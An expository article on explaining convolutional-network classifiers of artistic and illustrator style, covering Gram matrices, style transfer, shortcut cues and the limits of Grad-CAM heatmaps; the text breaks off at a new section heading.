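# Explaining what a convolutional network uses when it classifies style

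## What a style classifier does and what explaining it means

A style classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and labels its style. The label may be a movement such as Impressionism, a painter's name, the illustrator of a comic, or a type of architecture. Researchers have built many of these programs from convolutional neural networks (CNNs), models that learn from labelled examples to sort images. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 instead uses vision-language models (VLMs), which take both images and text as input.

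Most ideas about how to explain a style classifier come from object recognition. When a network labels a photograph "dog", a person can circle the muzzle and ears, and anyone can check that the circle falls on the dog. A network that identifies the illustrator of a comic page may rely on how dense the ink lines are in every panel. A circle around that evidence would have to cover the whole page, and it wouldn't show whether the network used the line, the colour or the panel layout.

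### From pixels to a class score

A colour picture enters the network as a stack of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. The network's basic part is the filter, a small block of weights that slides over these grids. At each position the network multiplies every weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. For example, a 3-by-3 filter on a single grid might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. The products cancel over a flat grey patch, but their sum is large over an edge where dark changes to light from left to right. Each filter's output is one channel of the layer, and the grid of values a channel produces for a particular image is its feature map.

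In *Neural Style Representations and the Large-Scale Classification of Artistic Style*, Johnson (2016) trained a network of this kind to sort paintings into 70 styles. The first layer has 32 filters, each 3 by 3 and three grids deep, which gives each filter 27 weights. The second layer has 96 filters, which slide over the first layer's 32 feature maps and so respond to combinations of edges and colours. Later layers have 128, 160, 192 and 224 filters. Pooling layers between them shrink each feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. After pooling, a 3-by-3 filter covers a larger part of the picture, and the exact position of a stroke matters less. Johnson used a form of pooling that shrinks the maps more gradually than usual, because the usual kind would have discarded data too fast and forced a shallower network.

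The last layer turns the feature maps into one score per label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_c$ is the score for class $c$. Many networks, among them the residual network that Johnson also tried, first average each feature map over all its positions. The score is then

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} F_k(x,y)$$

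where $F_k(x,y)$ is the value of channel $k$ at one of $N$ positions, $w_{ck}$ is the weight that links the channel to the class, and $b_c$ is a constant. The formula makes it plain how a page-wide property can decide a label. If channel $k$ responds to fine parallel lines, every hatched inch of the page raises its average a little, and a positive weight passes the rise on to the illustrator's score. A dog's muzzle also raises an average, but through a handful of high values in one place. (Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of channels are active together, discard position in a similar way.)

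### What the labels supply

During training, the network computes probabilities for a batch of labelled pictures, and an optimisation procedure then slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have made the correct labels more probable. Johnson had 76,449 images, most of them from WikiArt, an online collection of artworks, and held back a tenth for testing. After 55 passes through the rest, the network ranked the correct label first for 27% of the held-back paintings. A 50-layer network already trained to recognise objects in photographs reached 37% after further training on the paintings. Both figures are ten years old. For comparison, blind guessing among 70 equally common labels would be right about 1.4% of the time, though the true baseline is somewhat higher because Johnson's labels were not equally common.

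Style classifiers are commonly built from networks already trained to recognise objects. *The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine* (2018) compared this approach with training from scratch, using variants of three well-known object-recognition networks on 77,000 paintings in 20 style classes. The approach matters for explanation because some of a style classifier's filters may have begun as detectors of fur or wheels.

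A style label such as "Rococo" applies to a whole picture, without marking the region that matters or listing the properties of the style. It also does not indicate that Rococo is closer to Baroque than to Minimalism. The usual training penalty depends only on the probability the network gives the correct label, so for a given probability of Rococo, the penalty is the same whether the network favours Baroque or Minimalism instead. The network can learn to use any cue that lowers the penalty, where a cue is any property of the image that changes the network's output. Nothing in the procedure favours brushwork over a signature in the corner. A signature is a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but is not part of the style. Digitisation may introduce other shortcuts. Johnson points out that the resolution of a scan can alter the texture of a painting. If most of the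 images in a class were scans from one museum, the network could identify the class by their resolution instead of by the style.

The evidence behind a style label varies. A movement label records a judgement by historians or cataloguers, while a painter's name often has documents to support it and a comic usually prints its illustrator's name. For architecture, the images are photographs of buildings. In *Does AI See like Art Historians?*, Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues (2026) had VLMs distinguish Art Nouveau, Baroque, Byzantine, Gothic and Romanesque buildings, and also used two sets of works from WikiArt.

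The difficulty of these tasks depends a good deal on how similar the classes are. *Inching Towards Automated Understanding of the Meaning of Art* (2023) reports in its survey of earlier work that CNNs match human experts on some styles, mostly using colour and texture, but have trouble telling Impressionism from Post-Impressionism or Mannerism from Baroque. Limpijankit and colleagues found a similar pattern in VLMs, which did well on a control set of five very different styles and worse on sets of closely related ones.

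### Style and content

Distinguishing style from content helps readers judge an explanation. Style is how a picture looks and how its maker worked, insofar as this groups it with others of the same movement, period, school or maker. Content is the objects, people and scenes the picture shows. Art historians and philosophers have given good reasons not to treat this distinction as absolute.

Meyer Schapiro, whose 1953 essay "Style" became a standard text for art historians and archaeologists, defined style as "constant form". According to *Vasari, Schapiro, Schaafsma* (2019), an article on the concept of style in rock art, he included technique, material and subject matter in the definition but gave priority to the elements of form and the relations among them. He also held that style is "directly grasped".

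Goodman (1975), in *The Status of Style*, went further and attacked the formula that subject is what an artist says and style is how the artist says it. Buildings and abstract paintings have styles, he observed, but no subject. The choice of subject can also be part of a style. If one historian describes the Renaissance through its battles and another through its arts, their styles differ in what they chose to write about. Goodman likewise treats Vermeer's and de Heem's different subjects as different ways of depicting life in seventeenth-century Holland.

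A classifier is therefore not necessarily wrong to use content. Limpijankit and colleagues found that a VLM associated trees and forests with Romanticism much more strongly than the art historians on their team did, and they describe this as content bias. They may well be right that the association is too strong. But a taste for wild nature could reasonably count as a feature of Romantic style, and on Goodman's view, trees can be part of a style even though they are content.

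Goodman defines style as those features of what a work says, expresses or exemplifies that are characteristic of an author, period, place or school. A literal signature is not part of style in this sense, even though it identifies the maker, and neither is the chemistry of the pigments. He gives the example of a novelist whose sentences have a second word beginning with a consonant more often than usual. This quirk might identify the author reliably, but the novels do not exemplify it, just as a tailor's swatch is a sample of a cloth's colour and texture but not of its size. A CNN can easily learn to use a similar quirk in pictures, such as a slight regularity in neighbouring pixels. An explanation that reported this regularity would be correct about the network but would not describe a feature of style in Goodman's sense.

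Goodman concedes that his distinction can be hard to apply, and *Goodman on the concept of style* (2000), a reply in the *British Journal of Aesthetics*, raises conceptual difficulties with his account. Style has also lost standing among art historians. Elsner (2003), in *Style*, notes that it dominated art history for nearly all of the twentieth century until the upheavals of the 1970s and 1980s, and that the 1996 edition of the handbook he was writing for had no entry on it. Limpijankit and colleagues, half of whom are art historians, call style a messy concept that remains central to research and teaching.

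### Where, what and why

An explanation of a prediction can tell us where in the picture the evidence is, what property it consists of, or why that property indicates the class. When the prediction is "dog", one of these answers usually makes the others obvious. A heatmap, which scores each region by its importance to the prediction, highlights the dog's head. The viewer recognizes the head and needs no explanation of why it indicates a dog.

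On the comic page, the questions of where, what and why have different answers. Suppose the network relies on hatching. Where it finds the evidence is everywhere except the speech balloons, and what it finds there is closely spaced parallel pen strokes. The strokes count as evidence for this illustrator because this illustrator's pages in the training set have more of them than the other illustrators' pages do. This explanation of why is comparative, and it could change if someone added another illustrator who hatches heavily to the training set. Goodman's account of style is also comparative, since he counts a property as stylistic only when it associates a work with one artist, period or school rather than another.

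No measurement on the network can settle whether the hatching reflects the illustrator's practice or just which pages someone happened to scan. Answering that question requires knowledge of the illustrator.

The motivating example in Limpijankit and colleagues' paper shows how an explanation can fail to identify what in an image the model used. The VLM had classified a crowded black-and-white print as Northern Renaissance. Other images that produced similar internal activations shared the print's general motif, but they didn't show which part of the motif mattered. When the researchers used small patches of images instead, they could separate the monstrous creatures (content) from the dense crosshatching (form).

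### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network used, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. A curator would probably accept that a network recognised a Van Gogh by its swirling strokes, even if the network had relied on the lighting in one museum's photographs. The same curator would find the true explanation, about the lighting, absurd.

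The two properties need different tests, and Limpijankit and colleagues ran one of each on their VLMs. To measure effect on the output, they divided each picture into sixteen patches, blurred the four they had linked most strongly to the style, and recorded how far the probability of the correct style fell compared with blurring four random patches. To measure plausibility, they showed six art historians a work and three candidate concepts and asked how relevant each concept was to the style. High ratings mean that the concepts fit what art historians know, but the ratings, high or low, cannot establish whether the model used those concepts. The blurring test gives only coarse evidence about faithfulness, because blurring a patch degrades its line, its texture and whatever it depicts all at once.

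### Three claims to test

People who find style classifiers hard to explain tend to assume that the evidence is spread across the picture, that it often has no everyday name, and that there is no agreed answer to check an explanation against. Each of these is a factual claim that may be true of one classifier and false of another.

Limpijankit and colleagues describe style as diffuse and designed their method around that. Their blurring test counts partly against a strong version of this claim, in which the evidence is spread perfectly evenly across the image. If it were, the choice of patches would make no difference, but the four chosen patches mattered more than four random ones, and the difference was statistically significant in almost all cases. These tests used VLMs, mostly on art with figures and scenes. The evidence could be spread far more evenly for a CNN that measures line density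 on comic pages, and far less evenly for one that relies on the artist's signature.

The claim that style cues may lack everyday names is easier to accept. Johnson says that any observer can sense a painting's style, even if it takes training to articulate it, and Goodman thinks we normally grasp a style without being able to analyse it into features. Specialists, however, do have a vocabulary for style. The Swiss art historian Heinrich Wölfflin described the change from Renaissance to Baroque in paired terms such as linear and painterly, or closed and open form, and *The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine* looked for correlations between those pairs and what its CNNs had learned. *WP-CLIP* (2025) uses the vision-language model CLIP to predict Wölfflin's principles, on the grounds that brushstrokes or colour alone are not enough to identify them. So a cue that a layman cannot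 name may have a name among specialists. Other cues may have no name at all, because nothing in training confines a network to properties that people have put into words.

Explanations of a style classifier are hard to check because there is no agreed answer about which parts of an image show its style. With a dog, an annotator can outline the animal and a researcher can measure how much of a heatmap falls inside the outline. Nobody can draw such an outline for Rococo, and art historians agree only moderately even on which style a work belongs to. Where documents settle the label, as they do for most comics, two experts may still recognise the same artist for different reasons. Even if all the experts gave the same reasons, researchers could use them only to test whether an explanation is plausible, since the network may have reached the same label from other cues.

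## How a convolutional network represents style

A convolutional network can represent in detail how a picture looks without being trained on style labels. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) showed this in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* with VGG-19, a 19-layer network trained to recognise objects in photographs. To repaint a photograph in the style of a chosen painting, they used the same network to measure both what a picture shows and how it looks. They measured how it looks with the Gram matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of channels is active together. Researchers still use the Gram matrix, which is simple enough to calculate by hand.

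### Separating style from content

The feature maps of one layer fit into a single table, $F$, with a row for each channel and a column for each position in the picture. Gatys and colleagues first examined how much of a photograph such a table preserves. They started from an image of random noise and changed its pixels little by little until its table matched the photograph's. The network's weights stayed fixed throughout. The quantity they reduced was

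$$L_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,k}\left(F_{ik}-P_{ik}\right)^2$$

where $P$ is the photograph's table, $F$ is the new image's table, $i$ numbers the channels and $k$ numbers the positions. When they matched an early layer, the noise turned into an almost perfect copy of the photograph. When they matched a late layer, the objects came back in their places but the exact pixels did not. They therefore took the feature maps of the late layers as the representation of content.

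For style they computed the Gram matrix of each layer:

$$G = FF^{\mathsf T}, \qquad G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

To get the entry for two channels, multiply their values at each position and add up the products. The researchers then went back to random noise and changed its pixels until its Gram matrices matched those of a painting, by reducing

$$L_{\text{style}} = \sum_l \frac{w_l}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(G^l_{ij}-A^l_{ij}\right)^2$$

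where $A^l$ is the painting's Gram matrix at layer $l$, $N_l$ is the number of channels, $M_l$ is the number of positions and $w_l$ sets how much the layer counts. The result was a kind of wallpaper made from the painting, with its colours and local structures but not its composition. Matching only the first layer reproduced very small structures. As they added later layers, up to five in all, the structures grew larger and more complex.

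To repaint a photograph, they minimised the weighted sum $\alpha L_{\text{content}} + \beta L_{\text{style}}$, with $\alpha$ a thousand or ten thousand times smaller than $\beta$. They repainted a photograph of riverside houses in Tübingen in the styles of paintings by Turner, Van Gogh, Munch, Picasso and Kandinsky. In each result, the houses stay where they were in the photograph, while the colours and local structures come from the painting.

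Gatys and colleagues concluded that a convolutional network represents content and style separably, so that one can change either while holding the other roughly constant. They acknowledged that the separation is incomplete. Usually no image matches both the photograph's content and the painting's style exactly, and weighting style heavily leaves hardly any of the photograph visible. Their evidence is a set of example pictures, and they did not measure how well the separation worked.

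"A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style" suggests that a network trained on objects also learns to represent style because it has to recognise a dog in any light and against any background, which is easier if it represents the dog's identity separately from its appearance. This is a guess, and the image experiments do not depend on it.

### The Gram matrix by hand

Take a layer with two channels and a picture with four positions. Suppose that the first channel responds to fine parallel lines and the second to brown ink:

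$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&0\\1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad G=FF^{\mathsf T}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Each 2 on the diagonal comes from multiplying a channel by itself, and means that the channel is active at two positions. The other entry comes from multiplying the two channels together, and is 1 because lines and brown ink coincide only at the first position. It appears twice because the table is symmetric.

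Reordering the four columns, for instance back to front, does not change $G$, because each sum still contains the same four products. In general, if $\Pi$ is a matrix that reorders the positions, then $(F\Pi)(F\Pi)^{\mathsf T} = F\Pi\Pi^{\mathsf T}F^{\mathsf T} = FF^{\mathsf T}$. Someone with only the Gram matrix therefore could not work out where on the page the brown lines were.

The Gram matrix captures how much two channels coincide, which their averages do not. If the second channel changes to $[1,0,1,0]$, each channel still has an average of ½, but lines and brown ink now coincide at two positions, and the joint entry rises from 1 to 2. One illustrator's brown hatching and another's black hatching beside patches of flat brown could produce the same two averages but different Gram matrices.

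The reordering applies to positions on the feature map, not to pixels. Shuffling the pixels of a drawing would break up its lines and change the feature maps themselves. A position in a later layer also summarises a larger patch of the picture. Based on VGG-19's filter and pooling sizes, a position in the first layer covers a patch 3 pixels wide, and one in the last of the five layers that Gatys and colleagues used for style covers a patch 156 pixels wide. A Gram matrix from that last layer can therefore capture the presence of a face or a row of arches, but not where it is in the picture.

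A Gram matrix discards the positions of features, which matters more for some parts of style than others. Of Wölfflin's paired terms, linear and painterly concern how edges and strokes look, which a Gram matrix could plausibly register. Closed and open form concern how a composition relates to its frame, and much of that is lost without positions. Comics are a clearer example, since panel layout alone is enough to tell manga works apart, without the characters or the text, according to *How Panel Layouts Define Manga* (2024). A description of style that omits page layout would therefore miss a useful cue.

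### Pooling in a trained classifier

A style classifier does not have to compute a Gram matrix, and an ordinary one has no step that multiplies feature maps in pairs. But many networks average each feature map just before the score, so the order of positions in those maps does not affect the score, just as it does not affect a Gram matrix.

Averaging alone discards more than the Gram matrix does. In the example above, both versions of the picture have averages of ½ and ½, so a classifier given only these averages would score them the same whatever its weights. Adding one more filter before the averaging can distinguish them. This filter adds the two channels and subtracts 1, and the standard activation function in these networks then replaces negative results with zero. The output is $[1,0,0,0]$ for the original picture, with an average of ¼, and $[1,0,1,0]$ for the altered picture, with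 an average of ½. The new channel responds specifically to brown lines. Training can produce a filter like this if the combination helps to predict the label, and the classifier then has the information in the Gram matrix's joint entry without the matrix.

The original VGG-19 passes its last grid of values to layers that have a separate weight for every position, instead of averaging over the grid. A classifier built that way can learn that a dark lower-left corner counts towards a class. Gatys and colleagues left those layers out. The smaller pooling windows between a network's layers each blur position by only a few pixels. To claim that a particular classifier ignores layout, one must therefore check how its last layers work. Even a network that averages at the end can use layout, because a late filter that covers a large patch can respond to the corner where four comic panels meet, and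 the average of that channel rises with the number of such corners.

### Gram matrices as features for classification

At the time, researchers who wanted to classify artworks by period trained classifiers on a network's raw activations. Gatys and colleagues conjectured that features like theirs, which ignore position, might do better. Johnson tried Gram matrices on his 70 styles of painting a year later. He computed them at five layers of VGG-19 and trained a random forest on each. (A random forest is a large set of decision trees that vote on the label.)

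| Layer of VGG-19 | Features per painting | Paintings labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| First block | 2,016 | 27.8% |
| Second block | 8,128 | 29.0% |
| Third block | 32,640 | 33.5% |
| Fourth block | 130,816 | 9.8% |
| Fifth block | 130,816 | 10.2% |

The Gram matrix from VGG-19's third block outperformed the network that he had trained from scratch on the paintings (27%) and came fairly close to the 50-layer network that he had adapted from object recognition (37%), even though VGG-19 had received no training on the paintings. The feature counts suggest that he dropped the diagonal of each matrix and kept only the entries for pairs of different channels, since the first block's 64 channels form 2,016 such pairs. If so, the forests relied on how channels coincide, without a direct measure of how active each one was.

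The results in the table can't establish that style lies in the early and middle layers and is missing from the late ones, because a low score can mean that the classifier failed to extract the information rather than that the information was absent. The fourth and fifth blocks supply nearly twice as many features as there were training paintings, and a forest may have trouble finding the useful ones among so many. Johnson's other results also suggest that low scores can come from the classifier. A simple linear classifier that received all five matrices at once scored about 13%, although the third block's matrix alone had given 33.5%. When he compressed the first block's features but kept 90% of their variance, the forest's accuracy fell from 27.8% to 17%.

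He concluded that the Gram matrices are relevant to style as art historians define it but do not quite capture it. He did not compare them with raw activations from the same network, so the conjecture remained open.

### Which layers identify an illustrator

Researchers can study the same question about layers in comics, where the labels are much more certain. Laubrock and Dubray (2018), in *CNN-based Classification of Illustrator Style in Graphic Novels*, classified roughly 50,000 pages from about 200 comic books by illustrator. They used features from Inception V3, another convolutional network trained on photographs, and trained only the classifier that took those features as input. The main part of Inception V3 is a stack of "mixed" layers, each of which applies filters of several sizes side by side. Laubrock and Dubray varied which of these layers the classifier could use.

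Using only the lowest mixed layer, the classifier named the right illustrator for 92% of the test pages. Adding higher layers raised this to over 97%. Above mixed layer 5, the researchers saw signs that the classifier was overfitting, or fitting peculiarities of the training pages that did not carry over to the test pages. They inferred that texture-like features of moderate complexity were enough. When they varied the input images, they found that page layout and colouring also contributed a good deal.

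Laubrock and Dubray repeated the experiment with Xception, a more efficient network, and published the results in the 2019 conference abstracts of DHd, the annual meeting of digital humanities researchers in the German-speaking countries. This version describes the features exactly: for each page, they averaged every channel over all positions and used the list of averages as the page's signature. They tested each layer alone and in combination with the layers below it. Middle layers alone gave the best accuracy, which they attribute to hatching, texture and the sweep of the line rather than parts of objects or particular motifs. Averaging discards the order of positions, so if layout also contributed, it must have done so through filters that respond to panel borders and corners, as described above.

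How much we can learn about illustrators from these accuracies depends on which pages were in the test set. The DhD experiment used 90% of the pages of every book for training and the other 10% for testing, so every book appeared in both sets. *Computational Analysis and Visual Stylometry of Comics using Convolutional Neural Networks*, a smaller study that the two researchers presented in June 2018, also split each comic, with nine pages for training and a tenth for testing. If they divided the pages in the same way for the Inception V3 experiment, which seems likely, a classifier could have reached 97% by recognising books, because the pages of one book share a palette, a letterer, a cast of characters, a paper stock and probably a scanner.

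The labels make this worse because the smaller study had 95 works by 87 authors, so at least 79 authors were represented by only one work. For them, "drawn by this person" and "from this book" were the same label, and testing on those pages could not separate the two. This also weakens the inference from overfitting, since a test page from a book used in training can show whether the classifier has fitted single pages too closely, but not whether it has fitted the book. Colour is a further problem, because in many American comics it is chosen by a colourist, not the illustrator.

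In the DHd experiment, however, something in the features did carry over from book to book. Different works by one author tended to group together, and the classifier confused books within a genre more often than books from different genres. A mistake in the smaller study shows how hard it is to identify what carries over. The classifier assigned a page of *Batman: The Long Halloween*, drawn by Tim Sale, to David Mazzucchelli, who drew *Batman: Year One*, and ranked Sale second. The two artists may draw alike in some respect, or the cue may have been Batman himself. A better test would train on one work by an illustrator, test on another, and measure how far accuracy falls.

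### Textures and ornament

The Gram matrix comes from the study of texture. Vision scientists describe a texture by its statistics. Two patches of gravel differ stone by stone but share the same statistics, and an image with those statistics will look like gravel. The idea goes back to Béla Julesz, who proposed that people perceive texture through local correlations between image features. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gram matrices sort textures the way people do. They used 5,640 images that human annotators had placed in 47 classes with names such as "striped", "woven" and "blotchy", and computed Gram matrices at five depths in each of 12 convolutional networks. An algorithm then sorted the images into 47 groups by the similarity of their matrices, without access to the class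 names.

The mutual information between the groups and the human classes measures how much knowing an image's group reduces uncertainty about its class. A perfect match would score about 5.5 bits. The best result was about 2.7 bits, equivalent to narrowing 47 equally likely classes to about seven. For most of the networks, the deepest layer gave the best match.

That trend is the opposite of Johnson's, whose accuracy collapsed in the late layers. The two experiments used different labels (named textures versus art-historical styles) and different methods. De Paolis and colleagues trained no classifier, so they avoided the problems that too many features cause for a random forest. Their result makes it less likely that late layers lack texture information. However, their algorithm groups textures by overall similarity, using every entry of the matrix, and a classifier trained on the 47 names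 might find the informative entries and do much better. Still, Gram matrices evidently do not arrange textures as people do, even when texture is all there is to describe, so it is an overstatement to equate "the style" of a painting with its Gram matrix.

Other ways of analysing the same kind of network reveal other properties. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Toumarkine and Vidal-Gorène (2025) studied nineteenth-century European ceramics that borrow from Islamic art, together with pages from the pattern books that may have spread the designs. They converted 381 photographs of ceramics and 248 scanned pages to greyscale, so that colour could not play a part, and ran them through VGG16, a close relative of VGG-19, without further training. Then they reduced the network's output to its main axes of variation and grouped the images.

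For the ceramics, the first axis seemed to run from flat plates and bowls to tall bottles, and the second from sparse to dense ornament, both properties a historian of ceramics would recognise. For the printed pages, the network's activations were strongest in the corners. Pages from the same volume tended to group together, partly because they shared borders and the shadow of the binding. When the researchers cropped the margins, several groups broke up or re-formed, and pages with a single motif separated more cleanly from pages with a continuous pattern. Nobody had trained the network to recognise volumes, but the binding shadow was already prominent in its general representation of the pages, so any classifier built on top could have used it as a shortcut.

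They also compared VGG16 with a newer convolutional network, EfficientNet, and with three transformers, including the vision-language model CLIP. They used each model to find the ceramics most similar to a given dish. VGG16's activations concentrated on the central medallion and the motifs around it, while EfficientNet's were often strongest at the rim. CLIP retrieved dishes of similar composition and palette, but the regions it weighted most were often at the edge or nearly blank. The researchers argue that VGG16 is easier to interpret, even though transformers retrieve similar images very well. They had no labels to check the groups against and judged them by eye, so they established only that VGG16's groupings are plausible to a historian. Testing whether the medallion was the reason for a match would take another experiment.

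### From a representation to a classifier's decision

All of these studies measure what someone can recover from a network's layers, which may not be what a given classifier uses. The classifiers built by Johnson and by Laubrock and Dubray were new models that used existing features. Their success shows that the features contain enough information to predict the label, but another classifier trained on the same pictures and labels may rely on something else in the pictures.

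de Paolis and colleagues point to research on object recognition where this has happened. Convolutional networks tend to classify photographs by texture more than by shape, yet later work found information about both in their layers. The preference for texture arises mainly in the final part of the network, which turns features into a decision. Had researchers measured only the layers, they would have found shape there and might have concluded that the network was using it. A classifier whose owner has trained all its layers further on art adds another uncertainty, since its channels may no longer respond to what they responded to in the original network.

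The two-channel example shows that two classifiers can represent a picture identically while one classifies it by line and the other by colour. Suppose that they share every filter and differ only in their last weights. The first multiplies the average of the line channel by 2 and ignores brown ink. The second multiplies the average of the brown channel by 2 and ignores lines. Both averages are ½ for the original picture, so both classifiers give a score of 1. Their feature maps and Gram matrices are also the same. To tell them apart, someone would have to read the weights, or remove the lines from the picture, leave the brown ink, and see which score drops to zero.

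## Reading a heatmap of a style decision

The two classifiers in the last example would produce different heatmaps, because the lines and the brown ink are in partly different places in that picture. On a page covered evenly in brown hatching, the two heatmaps would be identical because of how Grad-CAM, one of the most popular heatmap methods for convolutional networks, calculates them.

### How Grad-CAM works

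Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in 2017. It takes the feature maps of one layer, normally the last convolutional layer, and the score $s_c$ of the class that someone wants to explain. The gradient $\partial s_c/\partial F_k(x,y)$ measures how fast that score rises when channel $k$ becomes slightly more active at position $(x,y)$. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over all $N$ positions, which gives one weight per channel:

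$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial F_k(x,y)}$$

It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces negative results with zero:

$$M_c(x,y) = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k F_k(x,y)\right)$$

Finally, software stretches the result to the size of the picture, which gives hot areas their smooth outlines. The last grid of a ResNet50 is only 7 by 7 for a standard input of 224 by 224 pixels, so each value represents one forty-ninth of the picture.

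The method is easiest to follow in a network that averages each feature map just before the score. There the gradient for channel $k$ is $w_{ck}/N$ at every position, so averaging over positions leaves it unchanged. Before we replace the negative values, the map's values over all positions add up to the score minus the constant $b_c$, so the map divides this remainder among the positions.

In a 2-by-2 grid with one channel, a weight of 1.5 applied after averaging, and no constant term, each unit of activation contributes 1.5/4 = 0.375 to the score, wherever it occurs.

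| Activations | Average | Score | Grad-CAM map | Map rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 3 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | no range to rescale |
| 2.3, 1.9, 1.9, 1.9 | 2 | 3 | 0.86, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

Two pictures with the same amount of evidence can get the same score from the network but produce different heatmaps. The heatmap has a peak when the evidence is all in one corner, as with a dog's muzzle, and is flat when the evidence is spread evenly, as with hatching.

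The last column matters because people rarely see the raw values. Programs commonly rescale a heatmap for display by subtracting its smallest value and dividing by its range. This turns the third picture, whose evidence is almost even, into the same image as the first. A perfectly flat map has a range of zero, so it may come out entirely blue or entirely red, depending on how the program handles the division. Telling whether the evidence for a style is local or spread out therefore requires the values before rescaling.

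Suppose the channel in the second row responds to hatching, and another classifier has a channel for sepia colouring with the same weight and the same four activations. Both maps have a value of 0.75 at every position. Grad-CAM adds channels together, so a single classifier that used both would have a map of 1.5 everywhere, and the map would not show how much came from hatching and how much from colour.

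Replacing negative values with zero also hides evidence about features an illustrator avoids. Some illustrators are recognisable partly because they avoid hatching, as Hergé largely did. A classifier could represent this with a constant of 3 and a weight of −1.5 on the hatching channel. A page without hatching would score 3, and its heatmap would be zero everywhere.

A map for one class also doesn't show how that class compares with others. If hatching adds 3 to the scores of two illustrators, it appears in both of their maps but doesn't help separate them, because the ratio of their probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. Applying Grad-CAM to that difference, $s_A - s_B$, cancels the shared evidence. The resulting map comes closer to showing why the network chose one artist over the other, which is what an art historian would normally ask.

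### Heat where the network cannot see

Grad-CAM is less reliable for networks such as the original VGG models, which give each position in the last feature maps its own weight. Suppose a classifier gives the top two positions of the small grid a weight of 0.75 each and ignores the bottom two. If every activation is 2, the score is 3. Grad-CAM averages the gradients of 0.75, 0.75, 0 and 0 to get 0.375, then multiplies this by the activations. The map is again 0.75 at every position, so half of the heat falls on the two positions that the classifier ignores.

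In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (IJCAI 2025), Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau tested this on a realistic network. They built a variant of VGG16 and permanently set to zero the weights that connect the lower part of the last feature maps to the rest of the network, so the bottom 54 rows of a 224-row image (24%) could not affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of its validation photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the block. They then gave the blocked network composite images with one object in the visible area and another of the same class in the blocked strip.

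They measured the heat in the strip by dividing the Euclidean norm of that part of the map by the norm of the whole map. Grad-CAM averaged about 22% on both image sets. The correct score was zero and a completely flat map would score about 49%, so Grad-CAM favoured the visible part but was far from correct. Six related methods also put heat in the strip. Only HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position instead of by an average, scored zero. In the small example it would give 1.5, 1.5, 0 and 0.

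The researchers also proved, for a simple network with random weights, that Grad-CAM is on average positive wherever the image produces activity, even in a part that cannot influence the score. The proof does not cover trained networks, and few real classifiers have a quarter of their view blocked. However, the result is especially worrying for style because a densely drawn page produces activity nearly everywhere. A map that is warm all over could come from a network that uses the whole page or from one that uses only the top half. This error cannot arise at the last feature maps of a network that averages them before a single layer of weights, because the gradient there is the same at every position.

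### Saints and cities

For some art classifiers, people can mark in advance where the evidence should be. Painters identified Christian saints by standard attributes, such as Saint Jerome's lion, book and cardinal's hat. Pinciroli Vago (2021), in *Identification of salient iconography features in artwork analysis*, compared heatmaps from four methods with boxes that people had drawn around such attributes. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Grad-CAM and two of its later variants performed about equally well, and their simpler predecessor, CAM, did worse. Grad-CAM tended to produce wide, continuous areas that suited large symbols, while one of the variants, Smooth Grad-CAM++, was better at isolating several small ones.

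*Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (Fanelli, Cetinic and colleagues, 2026) cites an average overlap of 55% from this line of work and describes it as the overlap with marked iconographic elements. Pinciroli Vago's thesis reports average overlap for boxes around whole saints, so the figure may measure how well the maps locate the saint, a much larger target than a key or a halo.

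Even in this favourable case, the human-marked boxes were incomplete. In paintings of Saint Jerome, the maps highlighted an hourglass and the wilderness to which he retired, both part of his iconography, though nobody had marked them. In a painting of Saint Peter, the boxes derived from Grad-CAM missed his key and his book. Grad-CAM may have failed, or the network may have recognised him without them. A score against human boxes measures whether the map is plausible, so a low score doesn't show which of these happened.

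Researchers can't score a heatmap of hatching by comparing it with a box. The comparison requires them to choose a threshold and keep only the values above it, and if the map is flat, that leaves either the whole page or nothing.

City recognition looks at first like a similar problem, because a label such as "Tokyo" names no object in the photograph. Yet the maps often land on things with everyday names. Shi, Khademi and van Gemert, in *Deep Visual City Recognition Visualization*, trained four convolutional networks to tell street views of Tokyo from street views of Pittsburgh. They kept the hottest areas of each Grad-CAM map and used a separate model to label every pixel with an object category. For each category they then calculated

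$$R = \frac{\text{pixels of the object inside the hot areas}}{\text{all pixels of the object in that city's images}}$$

Skyscrapers and ground stood out only for Pittsburgh, and signboards and fences only for Tokyo. Residents of either city would probably find these differences convincing.

The word "signboard", however, comes from the second model. The classifier may have used the lettering, the saturated colours or the sharp rectangular edges. It may also have had easier cues available, since two shallow networks with three or four convolutional layers reached accuracies of 98% and 99%, and the maps of a shallow network sometimes peaked on the sky. The four networks agreed on almost every image, although their maps differed considerably. A difference in cameras or image processing between the two collections could produce accuracies like these, but it would not correspond to any object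 that the second model could name.

Heatmaps for architectural style are probably harder to read than those for saints but easier than those for hatching. If a map for "Gothic" peaks on a pointed arch, the viewer can name the part and give a textbook reason why it matters. But the same building may also have tracery across the whole façade, and a map that covers the façade would be as hard to read as one that covers a comic page.

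### Printing technique or sitter

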